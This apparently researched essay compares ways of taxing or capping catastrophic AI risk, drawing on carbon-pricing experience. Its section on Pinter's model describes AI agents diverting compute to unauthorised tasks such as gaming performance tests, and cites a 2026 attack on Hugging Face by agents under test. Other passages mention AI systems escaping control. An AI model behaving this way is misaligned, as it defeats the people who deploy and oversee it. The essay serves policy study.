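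For an 18-month takeoff, the value of a month is proportional to the total hazard at full speed. The added probability is therefore largest when the full-speed risk is about 63 percent, and falls on either side. If the same rule holds at 95 percent, an extra point of research adds only about 0.10 points, less than in the 25 percent case. Someone who is almost sure that AI will end in disaster would then put a lower price on the next unit of development than someone who thinks the odds are one in four. That price correctly reflects what one more unit adds, but it is a poor guide to how worried people should be about AI development as a whole.

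A short takeoff also lowers the marginal effect. If the same danger is spread over 9 months instead of 18, each month at a given level is more dangerous, so the added risk from longer exposure cancels more of the benefit of extra safety knowledge.

The marginal effect also depends on how fast the industry is already moving. Gan reports the probability of catastrophe when all labs use the same research share and everything else stays at the baseline. The takeoff lengths follow from the formula for arrival dates.

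| Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe | Average rise per point since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 months | 40% | |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% | 2.4 points |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 18 months | 75% | 0.4 points |
| 75% | 16 months | 79% | 0.2 points |

Speeding up research by one percentage point does over ten times as much harm when labs are running at between 5 and 10 percent of full speed as when they are running at between 50 and 75 percent. The marginal harm of carbon usually falls as emissions fall, since another tonne does less damage in a cooler world. The marginal harm of AI research rises as labs slow down, because one more point is a larger proportional increase and saves more time, and because the catastrophe is less likely to happen without it. An agency that measured the harm at full speed would get a figure far too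 low for an industry that had already slowed to a safer pace.

These calculations move compute from customers to capability research. Adding compute to the whole industry is a different change, and it might raise or lower the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. But because firms also change how they divide their resources, the effect on the risk of doom when it arrives changes sign at a certain market size.

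### When faster progress lowers the risk

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner think that faster technological progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a model in which the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Cumulative hazard is then the sum, over every level of technology, of

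(hazard rate at that level) × (time spent at that level)

Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level and leaves the hazard rate there unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has to pass through a dangerous stage in which the hazard is 0.5 percent a year. Passing through it in 20 years adds 0.10 to cumulative hazard, and doubling the speed of progress cuts that to 0.05. A world that stopped in the middle of the stage and stayed there would face the same hazard every year, so a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

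Going back to an earlier stage of development doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower for a while, but people would then have to get through the 20th century's nuclear standoffs again.

This argument works only if the hazard eventually falls toward zero, because otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to fall because people get richer. As they do, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if *η* is above 1,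 meaning that the value of extra income falls fairly quickly.

Their simulation uses an *η* of 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year and a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The hazard begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. A sudden jump of ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. These numbers, like Gan's, are illustrative.

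Gan's step hazard corresponds to a special case that Trammell and Aschenbrenner study. They let part of the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 2, doubling the speed makes that part four times as high for half as long, so the total danger from it doubles. If the power is one half, the total falls by about 30 percent. If the power is 1, as in Gan's step hazard, the total stays the same.

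Speed by itself therefore never adds danger in Gan's model. Faster progress lowers the total risk from state hazard and doesn't change the risk from step hazard. Speed does harm only because safety knowledge grows with calendar time, so it has less time to build up when labs go faster. Gan confirms this by setting the growth of safety knowledge to zero. The value of an extra month is then negative at every research share, and neither the labs nor a regulator who wanted less risk would have any reason to slow down.

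Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Their main result assumes that all technologies speed up together, including vaccines and other protective ones. In one of their examples, only the dangerous technology speeds up, while protective policies and tools improve at their own pace. Total risk then rises, and a large enough acceleration can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero.

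The two models thus disagree mainly about the source of protection. If protection comes from wealth and technology in general, faster progress brings it sooner. But if it depends on months of research on a particular kind of system, faster progress means less protection is in place when that system arrives.

Gan's assumption seems closer to the truth for a takeoff that lasts a year or two, because that is too short a time for people to become rich enough to demand much more safety, or for governments to write and enforce strict rules. A lab that moves compute from customers to capability research is also speeding up only one technology, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up all technologies. Their argument is stronger against a slowdown that lasts decades, or one that stops at a level where AI is already dangerous.

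Another weakness is that Gan's calibration assumes safety knowledge grows at a constant rate, however capable the labs' models are. If stronger AI made safety research much faster, waiting at a low level of capability would be worth less.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments respond well to danger, and a bad enough response can reverse the effect of faster growth. Where the danger comes from developing new technology, part of the benefit of speed depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. They say their result isn't an argument against regulation, because one of the main benefits of growth in their model is that strict regulation arrives sooner. Their 2025 revision states the conclusion in terms of the growth rate that minimizes risk, which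 they think is typically above zero and could easily be high.

Growiec and Prettner make the opposite assumption about wealth. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, advanced AI does not reduce the danger, and the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so faster growth makes each year more dangerous. When *η* is above 1, their planner will accept very little of this risk however fast the economy grows. Both papers assume the link between consumption and hazard, and nobody has data that would show which is right.

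### The evidence behind each model

Climate scientists have no comparable dispute about whether an extra tonne of carbon dioxide raises or lowers temperature. Physicists have known since the 19th century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and instruments have recorded its rising concentration since 1958. Climate models differ on how much warming follows, but they all show warming, and modellers can check them against past temperatures.

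For AI, analysts can observe how fast compute is growing and, to some extent, how companies use it, but they have to forecast how long a takeoff will last. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one leading lab, where work other than serving paying customers took at least 73 percent of the money spent on compute. The baseline assumes that such work takes 55 percent of the compute. For the period that Gan models, published forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

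The hazard estimate is based entirely on judgment. The AI Futures Project judged that the risk would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk. Gan applies the 40 percent figure to a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and chooses the growth rate of safety knowledge to match it.

That choice largely determines the marginal effect. A fall from 75 to 40 percent reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.88, or 0.073 for each month of the pause. This is close to the value of a month at full speed, 0.083, so the estimate of 0.23 percentage points mostly reflects one group's opinion about a policy that no government has tried.

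When Gan changes the share of state hazard in the total from one half to one quarter or three quarters, the value of a month only moves to about 0.094 or 0.072. This makes the result look more robust than it is, because each time Gan resets the growth of safety knowledge so that the pause still cuts the risk to 40 percent. If a pause only postponed the danger, the marginal effect would be negative.

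Researchers could partly measure whether safety knowledge builds up over time, and how fast. They could keep an AI model fixed, attack its safeguards with the same methods each year, and record how much new safety research lowers the attacks' success rate. A steady decline would be some evidence that the knowledge does build up, and would give a rough idea of the rate. It would be weaker evidence about the later stages of a takeoff, because a safeguard that stops human attackers might fail against an AI system that is itself trying to get past it.

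## Charging for AI risk: what unit to tax and whether a tax works

To make AI companies pay for the risk they add, a government would need a unit to tax. Carbon taxes are charged per tonne of carbon dioxide, which suits a corrective tax unusually well. The gas mixes through the atmosphere in a year or two, so a tonne from an Ohio power station causes the same warming as a tonne from a ship in the Pacific. No single emitter is large enough to change the harm that the next tonne does, so a government can set one price for everybody.

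Tonnes are also easy to measure. Each fuel contains a known amount of carbon, and a tax office can calculate emissions from the sales records of refineries, mines and pipelines. A company can escape the tax by moving its factory abroad, but any tonne it stops emitting reduces the harm, wherever the company is.

### Compute, tokens, capability and time

The table compares the tonne with four things that a government could charge AI developers for.

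| Unit | Does each unit do the same harm? | Can a government measure it? | How a company could avoid the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonne of carbon dioxide | Yes | Yes, from fuel sales | Move production abroad |
| Training compute | No, it depends on who uses it, when and for what | Mostly | Train abroad, or get more from each calculation |
| Tokens sold | No, and research sells none | Partly | Run models in-house |
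| Capability gained | Roughly, though higher levels are more dangerous | Only with tests | Score badly on purpose |
| Time gained | Only at a given stage of development | No | Claim that progress would have been as fast anyway |

Training compute is the easiest unit to measure. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that the European Union's AI Act already uses training compute as a rough guide to a model's risk.

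But the harm from a unit of compute varies. A developer can use the same chips to train a more dangerous model or to study how to control one. Outsiders find these hard to tell apart, and some safety research also makes models more capable. Better software also halves the compute needed for a given result every year or so. Unless the government kept raising its rate, a charge per calculation would raise about half as much from the same advance a year later.

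Faivre and Cen also argue that a tax on all training would discourage useful work. Most companies that sell AI products take a model somebody else trained and train it a little further for their own purposes. A tax on only very large training runs would spare these companies, but Faivre and Cen expect big developers to restructure their work to stay below any threshold.

A token tax applies when a customer uses a model. Irwin and colleagues propose that AI companies pay the government a percentage of their revenue from selling tokens. They want to protect tax revenue and living standards as AI replaces workers, not to prevent a catastrophe. They would exempt sales to other businesses so that the tax did little to discourage AI development, but a charge on catastrophe risk would have to discourage it.

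A token tax would also miss most of the danger, because new capabilities come from research. The leading lab whose accounts Gan cites spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers. The tax could even increase the risk, because making customers less profitable could lead a lab to move chips from serving them to research. In Gan's model, that shift raises the risk.

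Tokens are also awkward to count. The same sentence contains different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. A provider can underreport its sales or leave out the hidden tokens a model uses for reasoning. Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check the counts from outside, charge a standard rate if that fails, and inspect the model itself as a last resort. They say only inspection would work for now. A company that ran its own copy of a freely available model would escape the tax entirely. Tokens would be a better unit for harm that grows with use, such as AI-assisted fraud.

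### The first lab to reach a level

A charge on capability gained would target the danger more directly than a compute tax. If a rival matches a new model six months later with the same amount of compute, a compute tax charges both companies equally, although only the first advanced the frontier. A charge on capability gained would fall only on the first company. One suggested version would charge each new model according to how far its size exceeds some fraction, such as 30 percent, of the best existing model's size.

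The rival still adds some risk, because a second dangerous system can also escape control or fall into the wrong hands. When Gan gives each lab's frontier a fixed hazard, total risk rises with every lab added, from one to five. The right discount for followers therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from training something new and how much comes from its existence afterwards. Gan assumes that half comes from each.

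Charging the leader more would also weaken labs' incentive to race, because it would offset some of the advantage of being first. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the commercial prize by 2.5, and this contest is the main reason labs go so fast in the 75 percent case.

The difficulty is measurement, because a company taxed according to test scores has a reason to score badly. Faivre and Cen worry about the opposite kind of cheating, in which companies earn tax exemptions by passing safety tests without reducing the underlying risk much. Either way, a regulator would have to keep replacing the tests as models improved.

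Time gained fits Gan's model best, since most of the harm from faster research comes from leaving less time for safety research. But a government can't observe when a capability would have arrived without the extra research. It could publish a timetable of capability tests and charge labs for passing them early, but the timetable would rest on forecasts that differ by years. The correct charge would also change during the takeoff. In Gan's model, a delay near the end raises the risk, so the government would have to charge labs for speed at first and later pay them to finish quickly.

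### What the charge would come to

In Gan's baseline, devoting one more percentage point of the industry's compute to capability research throughout an 18-month takeoff raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.23 percentage points. Valuing each 0.01 points of added risk at $340 billion gives a corrective charge of about $7.9 trillion. This figure is an illustration based on assumed inputs, and it counts only harm to Americans alive today.

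Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware report after their first-quarter results. The charge is about 11 times that amount. One percent of $725 billion a year for 18 months is about $11 billion, a rough and probably generous estimate of what the extra point of compute costs. The next table compares the charge with that cost at several risk levels. Gan calibrates the model only for the 75 and 25 percent cases. The other three rows extend it to lower risks, using the rule that the value of a month is proportional to the total hazard.

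| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | Probability added by one more point | Charge | Charge per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.23 points | $7.9 trillion | about $730 |
| 25% | 0.14 points | $4.9 trillion | about $450 |
| 10% | 0.06 points | $2.2 trillion | about $200 |
| 1% | 0.007 points | $230 billion | about $21 |
| 0.1% | 0.0007 points | $23 billion | about $2 |

Nobody would pay $200 for permission to use a dollar's worth of chips, so a charge of this size works as a ban. Raising it from $2.2 trillion to $7.9 trillion would change nothing, because companies would already have stopped. In this range a government doesn't need an accurate price as long as it is confident that the price is far above what companies would pay. When the risk at full speed is around one in a thousand, the charge begins to act like an ordinary tax and reduces research without ending it, though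 it would still triple the cost of compute for research.

These figures leave out any benefit that faster progress brings to other people. Suppose AI raises US growth from 2 to 10 percent a year once the takeoff ends. One more point of research brings that date forward by three to four days, which makes income about 0.07 percent higher in every later year. Under the EPA's central discounting formula, 30 years of this gain are worth roughly $500 billion today. That is far less than $7.9 trillion but more than $230 billion, so on these invented numbers the right policy is a prohibitive tax if the risk at full speed is 10 percent and a subsidy if it is 1 percent.

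### What speed is worth to a lab

A much smaller charge might be enough to slow the race. In Gan's baseline, each month a lab saves is worth about 2.75 percent of the expected value of its business. Getting the money sooner accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and better odds of winning the prize account for the other 2.5.

Gan doesn't calculate a tax, but the model implies one. The three labs would be best off as a group if they all moved much more slowly. To make each lab choose that pace, a tax would have to take about 2.7 percent of the lab's expected value for each month it saved by moving faster, or $27 billion a month for a lab with an expected value of $1 trillion. The takeoff would then last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 6 percent.

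When one lab saves a month at full speed, the harm to Americans is about $24 trillion, roughly 900 times that charge. A government could therefore slow the labs without agreeing on the value of a life or the size of the loss. It would need to know how much speed is worth to the labs, which is a question about their finances. The answer here depends on Gan's assumptions about how the contest works.

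The charge would have to cover every serious competitor. In Gan's model, if only one of the three labs slowed to the pace that is best for the group, the others would cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what a rule covering all three would achieve. A country that taxed only its own AI labs could fall short in the same way.

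### Developers who disagree with the regulator

A charge that companies can afford faces another problem when they think AI is safer than the regulator does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study this in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using a model with one developer, many households and two periods. The developer can release its AI to everyone at once or test it on a limited group, and later decides whether to sell or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic than the public, and without regulation it considers only the harm to itself.

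Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product would earn its developer $100 million. The public expects it to do $300 million of harm, and the developer expects it to do $50 million of harm.

- A tax equal to the damage that actually occurs doesn't prevent the release, because the developer expects to pay only $50 million.
- A tax in advance, equal to the $300 million that the regulator expects, does prevent it.

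But under a tax in advance, an optimistic developer tests on too many people, because it thinks a test will probably lead to a profitable release and so values testing more than the public does. The regulator could correct this with a higher tax if it knew how optimistic the developer was, but if asked, the developer would pretend to be worried in order to pay less.

In the model, direct rules work better than taxes. A regulator that caps the size of the test and then approves or rejects the product gets the best outcome for society without knowing what the developer believes. The best simple tax at the release stage is either zero or the product's whole price, which makes every developer withdraw it. Such a tax has the same effect as a decision to approve or reject the product, and so does a $7.9 trillion charge.

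Taxing damage after it happens works poorly for a catastrophe. A company can't pay more than it owns, and no one could collect the tax if everyone died. A charge on frontier AI would have to come in advance and be based on the regulator's estimate of the risk.

The case for approval also has a weak point, because the model assumes that tests are reversible. If a test goes badly, the developer withdraws the product and the harm stops. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but a system capable of escaping human control might escape during the test. The model also leaves out rival developers, so it doesn't cover what happens when one company has to wait for approval and a foreign competitor doesn't.

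### Dearer compute and less safety research

A compute tax raises the price of safety research as well as other work that uses compute. Economists have modelled competing developers who split their spending between safety and performance. In their model, when the developers are alike, making compute more expensive lowers the risk of disaster only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does.

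Suppose a tax halves the compute every developer buys, and developers keep the same split between performance and safety. If performance is proportional to the compute spent on it and safety to the square root of the compute spent on it, performance falls by half and safety by only 29 percent, so the systems are safer for what they can do. If the relationships are the other way round, safety falls by half and performance by 29 percent, so the tax makes the systems less safe for what they can do.

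Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. In Gan's model, safety research depends on its share of compute, not the amount, so an across-the-board cut would slow capability but not safety research. That is the most favourable assumption for a tax. A government could avoid slowing safety research by exempting it from the tax, if it could tell which research qualified.

Subsidies can also raise the risk. In the model of competing developers, subsidizing a company that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually lowers the risk, but subsidizing one that is only slightly more safety-conscious often raises it.

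### Private and social returns to AI capacity

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models AI risk as coming from what AI systems do while they work for firms. Firms in the model give computing capacity to AI agents, and an agent may divert some of it from useful work to a task its owner never authorised, such as gaming a performance test. More diversion across the economy raises the chance of a shared disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. As an example of AI agents harming other firms, Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing.

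Each investor takes the chance of disaster as given, so three costs of expanding AI capacity are missing from private decisions:

- More capacity raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and diversion more tempting.
- A greater chance of disaster lowers the expected reward for useful work, which encourages still more diversion.
- The extra diversion makes the disaster itself more likely.

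When all three operate, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off, which supports a tax. But the result can reverse in an economy with two sectors. In Pinter's numerical example, one sector makes software and the other makes consumer devices. More AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so the software agents do more useful work and diversion falls across the economy. A small charge on capacity then raises or lowers welfare, depending on which sector is charged.

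The reversal disappears when buyers can easily substitute one good for the other. It also assumes that AI agents care about their firm's profits, which poorly describes a system that has escaped control. For that kind of catastrophe, Pinter's single-sector result is probably the better guide. The example still shows that, unlike a single carbon price, a single price for all compute may be wrong.

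Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply little diversion and little added danger from shared risk, but these answers are a weak basis for a tax rate.

### Adopting AI slowly while learning about it

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology focus on harm that is hard to undo. In their model, as Quartz describes it, a technology raises productivity in every sector but can also cause a disaster, and society learns about the danger over time. Slow adoption is best because, if the technology proves riskier than hoped, society can change course more easily before many industries depend on it. Firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm from misuse.

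Acemoglu and Lensman found taxes ineffective on their own. They suggest combining a tax with rules that keep the technology out of high-risk sectors until people understand it better.

The argument for waiting weakens if people learn mainly by using the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that learning from use can justify faster adoption as long as society can reverse it. A catastrophe that kills most people is the clearest case where it can't. Acemoglu and Lensman's model is also about how widely firms use AI, whereas much of the danger in Gan's model comes from training stronger systems before any customer has them.

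### Taxing profits and funding oversight

Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among the external costs of AI, but they don't propose a corrective tax for it because they think its probability and expected harm are too speculative to set a rate. They suggest that excess-profit or windfall taxes, which apply to profits above some normal level, may be appropriate instead for the dangers of very large models. These taxes reach the companies that gain most from such models and avoid arguments about what counts as a very large model.

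A windfall tax does little to change how fast a lab moves, however. The tax doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is, and a lab that spends heavily on research before it makes a profit would owe nothing during the race. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that it doesn't price particular harms at the margin. They also warn that companies may treat any tax as a fee that entitles them to carry on, which they find especially worrying where the harm is irreversible, as with unsafe AI development.

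Their stronger argument is that a tax could pay for oversight. Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority, while most other laws need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, was due to receive up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year. A 0.1 percent tax on $725 billion of capital spending would raise more than 70 times that. Congress would have to reserve the money for oversight, since otherwise it could be spent on anything.

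A levy could also pay for safety research, as Jones suggested when he asked whether governments should tax AI chips. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The probability would fall further, but the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, the probability falls to about 4 percent.

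## Setting the price from a limit on risk

In that last case, most of the reduction in risk comes from a common limit on research. A government that prefers a price can still base it on a limit by deciding how much risk to allow, then finding the charge that keeps companies within that amount. The United Kingdom has valued carbon in a similar way since 2009. Economists call this a target-consistent price because it is based on the cost of meeting a target, not an estimate of damage.

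### Britain's change of method

In December 2007 British officials adopted a damage-based value of £25.50 for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted that year, taken from the Stern Review and rising 2 percent a year. They dropped it in July 2009 and explained why in the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009).

Under the new method, officials rank ways of cutting emissions from cheapest to most expensive and work up the list until the cuts add up to the target. The cost per tonne of the last cut they need, called the marginal abatement cost, becomes the value of carbon.

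Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country must cut its emissions by 50 million tonnes a year. Insulation, electric buses, heat pumps and cleaner steel could each cut 20 million tonnes, at £40, £90, £150 and £300 a tonne. The country needs the first two and half of the third, so the carbon value is £150 a tonne. Any other policy that cuts emissions for less than that is worth adopting. A target of 70 million tonnes would raise the value to £300. If the cost of heat pumps fell to £100 a tonne, the carbon value under the original target would also fall to £100, although each tonne would do as much harm as before.

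The department gave three main reasons for the change:

- Estimates of the social cost of carbon ran from zero to more than £1,000 per tonne of carbon (about £270 per tonne of carbon dioxide). Models could not say what damage would follow a climate tipping point, or how quickly.
- The UK had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, European law and its own Climate Change Act. A damage-based value might have led it to miss them, or to overshoot at unnecessary cost.
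- If every country picked its own damage estimate, some could choose a low one and rely on the efforts of others.

The 2009 values differed by sector until 2030, because the European Union's carbon market already capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry. In September 2021 officials raised the values to reflect new evidence and the net zero emissions target, according to the UK government's *Environmental discount rate review conclusion*.

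| Basis of the value | Near-term value per tonne | Value for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, 2007 (2007 prices) | £33 for 2020 | £60 |
| Targets, 2009 (2009 prices) | £25 for 2020 in the carbon market, £60 elsewhere | £200 |
| Net zero target, current (2022 prices) | £273 for 2025 | £398 |

The current figures come from the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025). Officials test values 50 percent above and below the central figure, which gives a range of about £137 to £410 for 2025. Analysts use these figures to judge policies, and no company pays them. For example, analysts valued the carbon savings from a 2025 regulation on low-carbon heating at £153 million.

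### The judgement inside the target

The economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz argue for target-consistent pricing, in which a government chooses a temperature limit from the scientific evidence and then finds the prices and other measures that will meet it. They argue that integrated assessment models handle extreme risks too badly to guide policy. A commission they led in 2017 estimated that meeting the Paris Agreement's temperature goal would take a carbon price of $40 to $80 a tonne by 2020. The EPA later published a much higher damage-based figure for that year, so target-consistent pricing doesn't always give the larger number.

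Critics reply that the target itself contains a hidden estimate of damage. Somebody still has to decide that 2 °C of warming is too much, which means weighing the harm against the cost of avoiding it, even if nobody writes the comparison down. The two methods would give the same price if the target were exactly right, because the last tonne cut would then cost as much as the damage it prevented.

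The problem arises when officials use the price to judge the target itself. The Climate Change Committee's *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) estimates that the benefits of its path to net zero are 2.1 to 4.4 times the costs. The committee, which advises the UK government on emissions targets, used the official carbon values both to choose the measures in the path and to price the emissions saved, the largest single benefit. A stricter target would have raised the carbon values, and so the estimated benefit of each tonne saved.

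The committee accepts that its carbon values include damage only indirectly, through the climate science behind the target. It also tried the lower, damage-based values that Canada recommends, and in all its sensitivity tests the benefits were at least 1.8 times the costs. These results support the target better than the headline figure does. The British department made the same distinction in 2009, when it stopped using damage estimates to judge individual policies but kept them as evidence for setting targets.

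### A price or a limit

A government with a target can charge a price that should achieve it or forbid anything beyond it. If officials knew every company's costs, the two approaches would have the same effect. In a 1974 paper, *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman worked out which is better when officials don't know those costs.

Suppose cutting emissions turns out to cost more than officials expected. Under a tax, companies cut less and emissions exceed the plan. Under a limit, emissions stay on plan, but companies spend more on the last few cuts than those cuts are worth. In the simplest version of Weitzman's rule,

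advantage of a price over a limit = *σ*² × (*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the error in the officials' cost estimate. The cost of cutting one more tonne rises by *c* with each tonne cut, and the harm from one more tonne rises by *b* with each tonne emitted. A price is better when *c* is larger than *b*, and a limit is better when *b* is larger.

If the cost estimate is wrong by $10 in either direction, *c* is $1 and *b* is 25 cents, a price is better by $37.50 on average. If *b* is $4 instead, a limit is better by $150 on average. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the choice, unless harm tends to be high when costs are high.

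For carbon dioxide, *b* is very small over a single year, because one year's emissions add little to what is already in the air. That favours a tax. Harm that jumps at a known threshold calls for a limit just below it, but a threshold in an unknown place does not necessarily. Suppose a disaster costing $1 trillion will happen when some activity passes a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Each unit in that range adds a 1 percent chance of disaster, an expected cost of $10 billion, so *b* is zero and a price works well. A limit may be better if later units are more likely than earlier ones to cross the threshold.

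With AI, the choice between a price and a limit depends on what the government measures. In Gan's scenario, the last bit of capability adds about nine times as much hazard as the first, which favours a limit on capability unless the cost to labs of giving up capability rises even more steeply. The pattern is reversed for the share of compute that labs spend on research, where each of the first few percentage points does over ten times as much harm as each of the last few.

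Weitzman's rule assumes that the best amount is in the middle. When the harm from each extra point falls this quickly, the best choice may be at one end, either very little research or no restriction. A tax that turned out too low would leave labs near full speed, where the risk is still about 75 percent, and a strict limit would avoid that mistake.

### A monthly ceiling and a one-year deadline

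The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk that each frontier company may add, for example at 1 percent a month, with outside assessors judging the risk. Gan studies what a cap like this would require in the takeoff model described earlier, where the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. The regulator sets two numbers:

- a ceiling of 0.0492 a month on the hazard from all three labs together, or about 1.6 percent for each
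- a deadline, which means that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped

At full speed, the labs exceed the ceiling after about 13 months. Gan works backwards from the last and most dangerous model to see whether the labs could keep both promises.

1. With no safety research at all, the state hazard of that model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
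2. Safety knowledge therefore has to halve the hazard almost six times.
3. If labs put all their compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, which leaves 30 months.

The labs have enough time if safety research works as well as Gan assumes. If it works half as well, they need at least 34 months, and no rule can satisfy both promises. They have just enough time if research is 57 percent as productive as assumed, but in practice it must be more productive than that because labs also need some compute to build the models.

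Gan proposes that labs spend up to a year on safety research alone, then follow the development path they would have taken at full speed. Compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts capability research a year late needs an eighth of its compute for it instead of half. The table gives three versions of this plan, with productivity relative to the assumed value.

| Months of safety research first | Share of compute for safety afterwards | Lowest productivity that works | Value of services customers lose over five years | Risk of catastrophe at the assumed productivity |
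|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 87.5% | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| 7.5 | 40% | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% |
| 12 | 5% | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |

The first version works even if safety research is fairly unproductive, but customers get nothing until the takeoff ends in month 30. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the second is the cheapest version that keeps both promises, and the third fails. Evidence that safety research works well would therefore be valuable to customers as well as regulators, because it would cut the cost of a guarantee from 13 to 4.1 percent.

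Gan doesn't turn the ceiling into a price, but the first two versions allow a rough one. Suppose customers value five years of AI services at $3 trillion, an invented figure. Moving from the second version to the first costs them another $267 billion and removes six percentage points of risk, so each point costs about $45 billion to remove. At the official value of a life, each point of risk does $34 trillion of damage to Americans, more than 700 times as much. The price from the ceiling reflects only how cheaply labs could cut risk further. On these numbers, a government that believed the damage estimate should choose a much lower ceiling.

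### When safety research disappoints

Gan draws the contrast with Weitzman's paper. A ceiling fixes the danger and lets the delay vary, while a rule about how labs divide their compute does the opposite. One such rule, also from the AI Futures Project's list, sets minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. The table shows the delay under the ceiling and under this rule, both set so that the delay is exactly a year at the assumed productivity.

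| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Delay under minimum shares |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | 25 months | 12 months |
| A quarter | 52 months | 12 months |

A regulator who fears a rival more than an accident would prefer the second column of delays, and one who fears an accident more would prefer the first. If research achieves nothing, neither rule is safe, and the minimum shares would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

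The results also assume that what labs learn from weak models still protects them from strong ones. In a version of the model with only state hazard, where half of the knowledge loses its value by the end of the takeoff, the strategy of learning first works only if research is more productive than Gan assumes. Waiting to study stronger models doesn't easily solve this, because the labs might exceed the ceiling before they begin to learn.

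A monthly ceiling also does little to limit total risk. Staying at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed with no ceiling. The versions in the table above are much safer only because their hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator could cap cumulative hazard instead. Keeping the total probability to 8 percent over 30 months would mean an average hazard of about 0.0028 a month, roughly an eighteenth of the ceiling.

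### Tradable compute permits

Under a cap-and-trade system, a government issues a fixed number of permits to pollute and companies buy and sell them, so the market sets the price. The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005 with too many permits. Prices crashed, and regulators later tightened the cap. Two proposals from 2026 would apply cap-and-trade to AI.

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph suggests a cap on the total compute for high-stakes training runs. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, and safer developers would need fewer permits for the same run. Under a cap of 1,000 permits, for example, developers with a multiplier of one half could use 2,000 units of compute, and developers with a multiplier of 2 could use only 500.

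This links the price of a training run to its risk, but Christoph gives no rule for setting the cap, so the cap isn't linked to any limit on risk. Christoph also concedes that "compute is not harm". Trading is another problem because it sends permits to whoever will pay the most, which may well be the lab closest to a new and dangerous capability. As British officials noted about the carbon market, a company that cuts back under a fixed cap only frees permits for others. A lab that slowed down out of caution would make it cheaper for its rivals to speed up, unless it held on to its unused permits.

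Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, instead want AI companies to use computation more efficiently, which would cut emissions and let universities and small firms compete. Their cap is unrelated to catastrophe risk, although they worry that a few companies could gain unchecked power by being first to build AI as capable as people.

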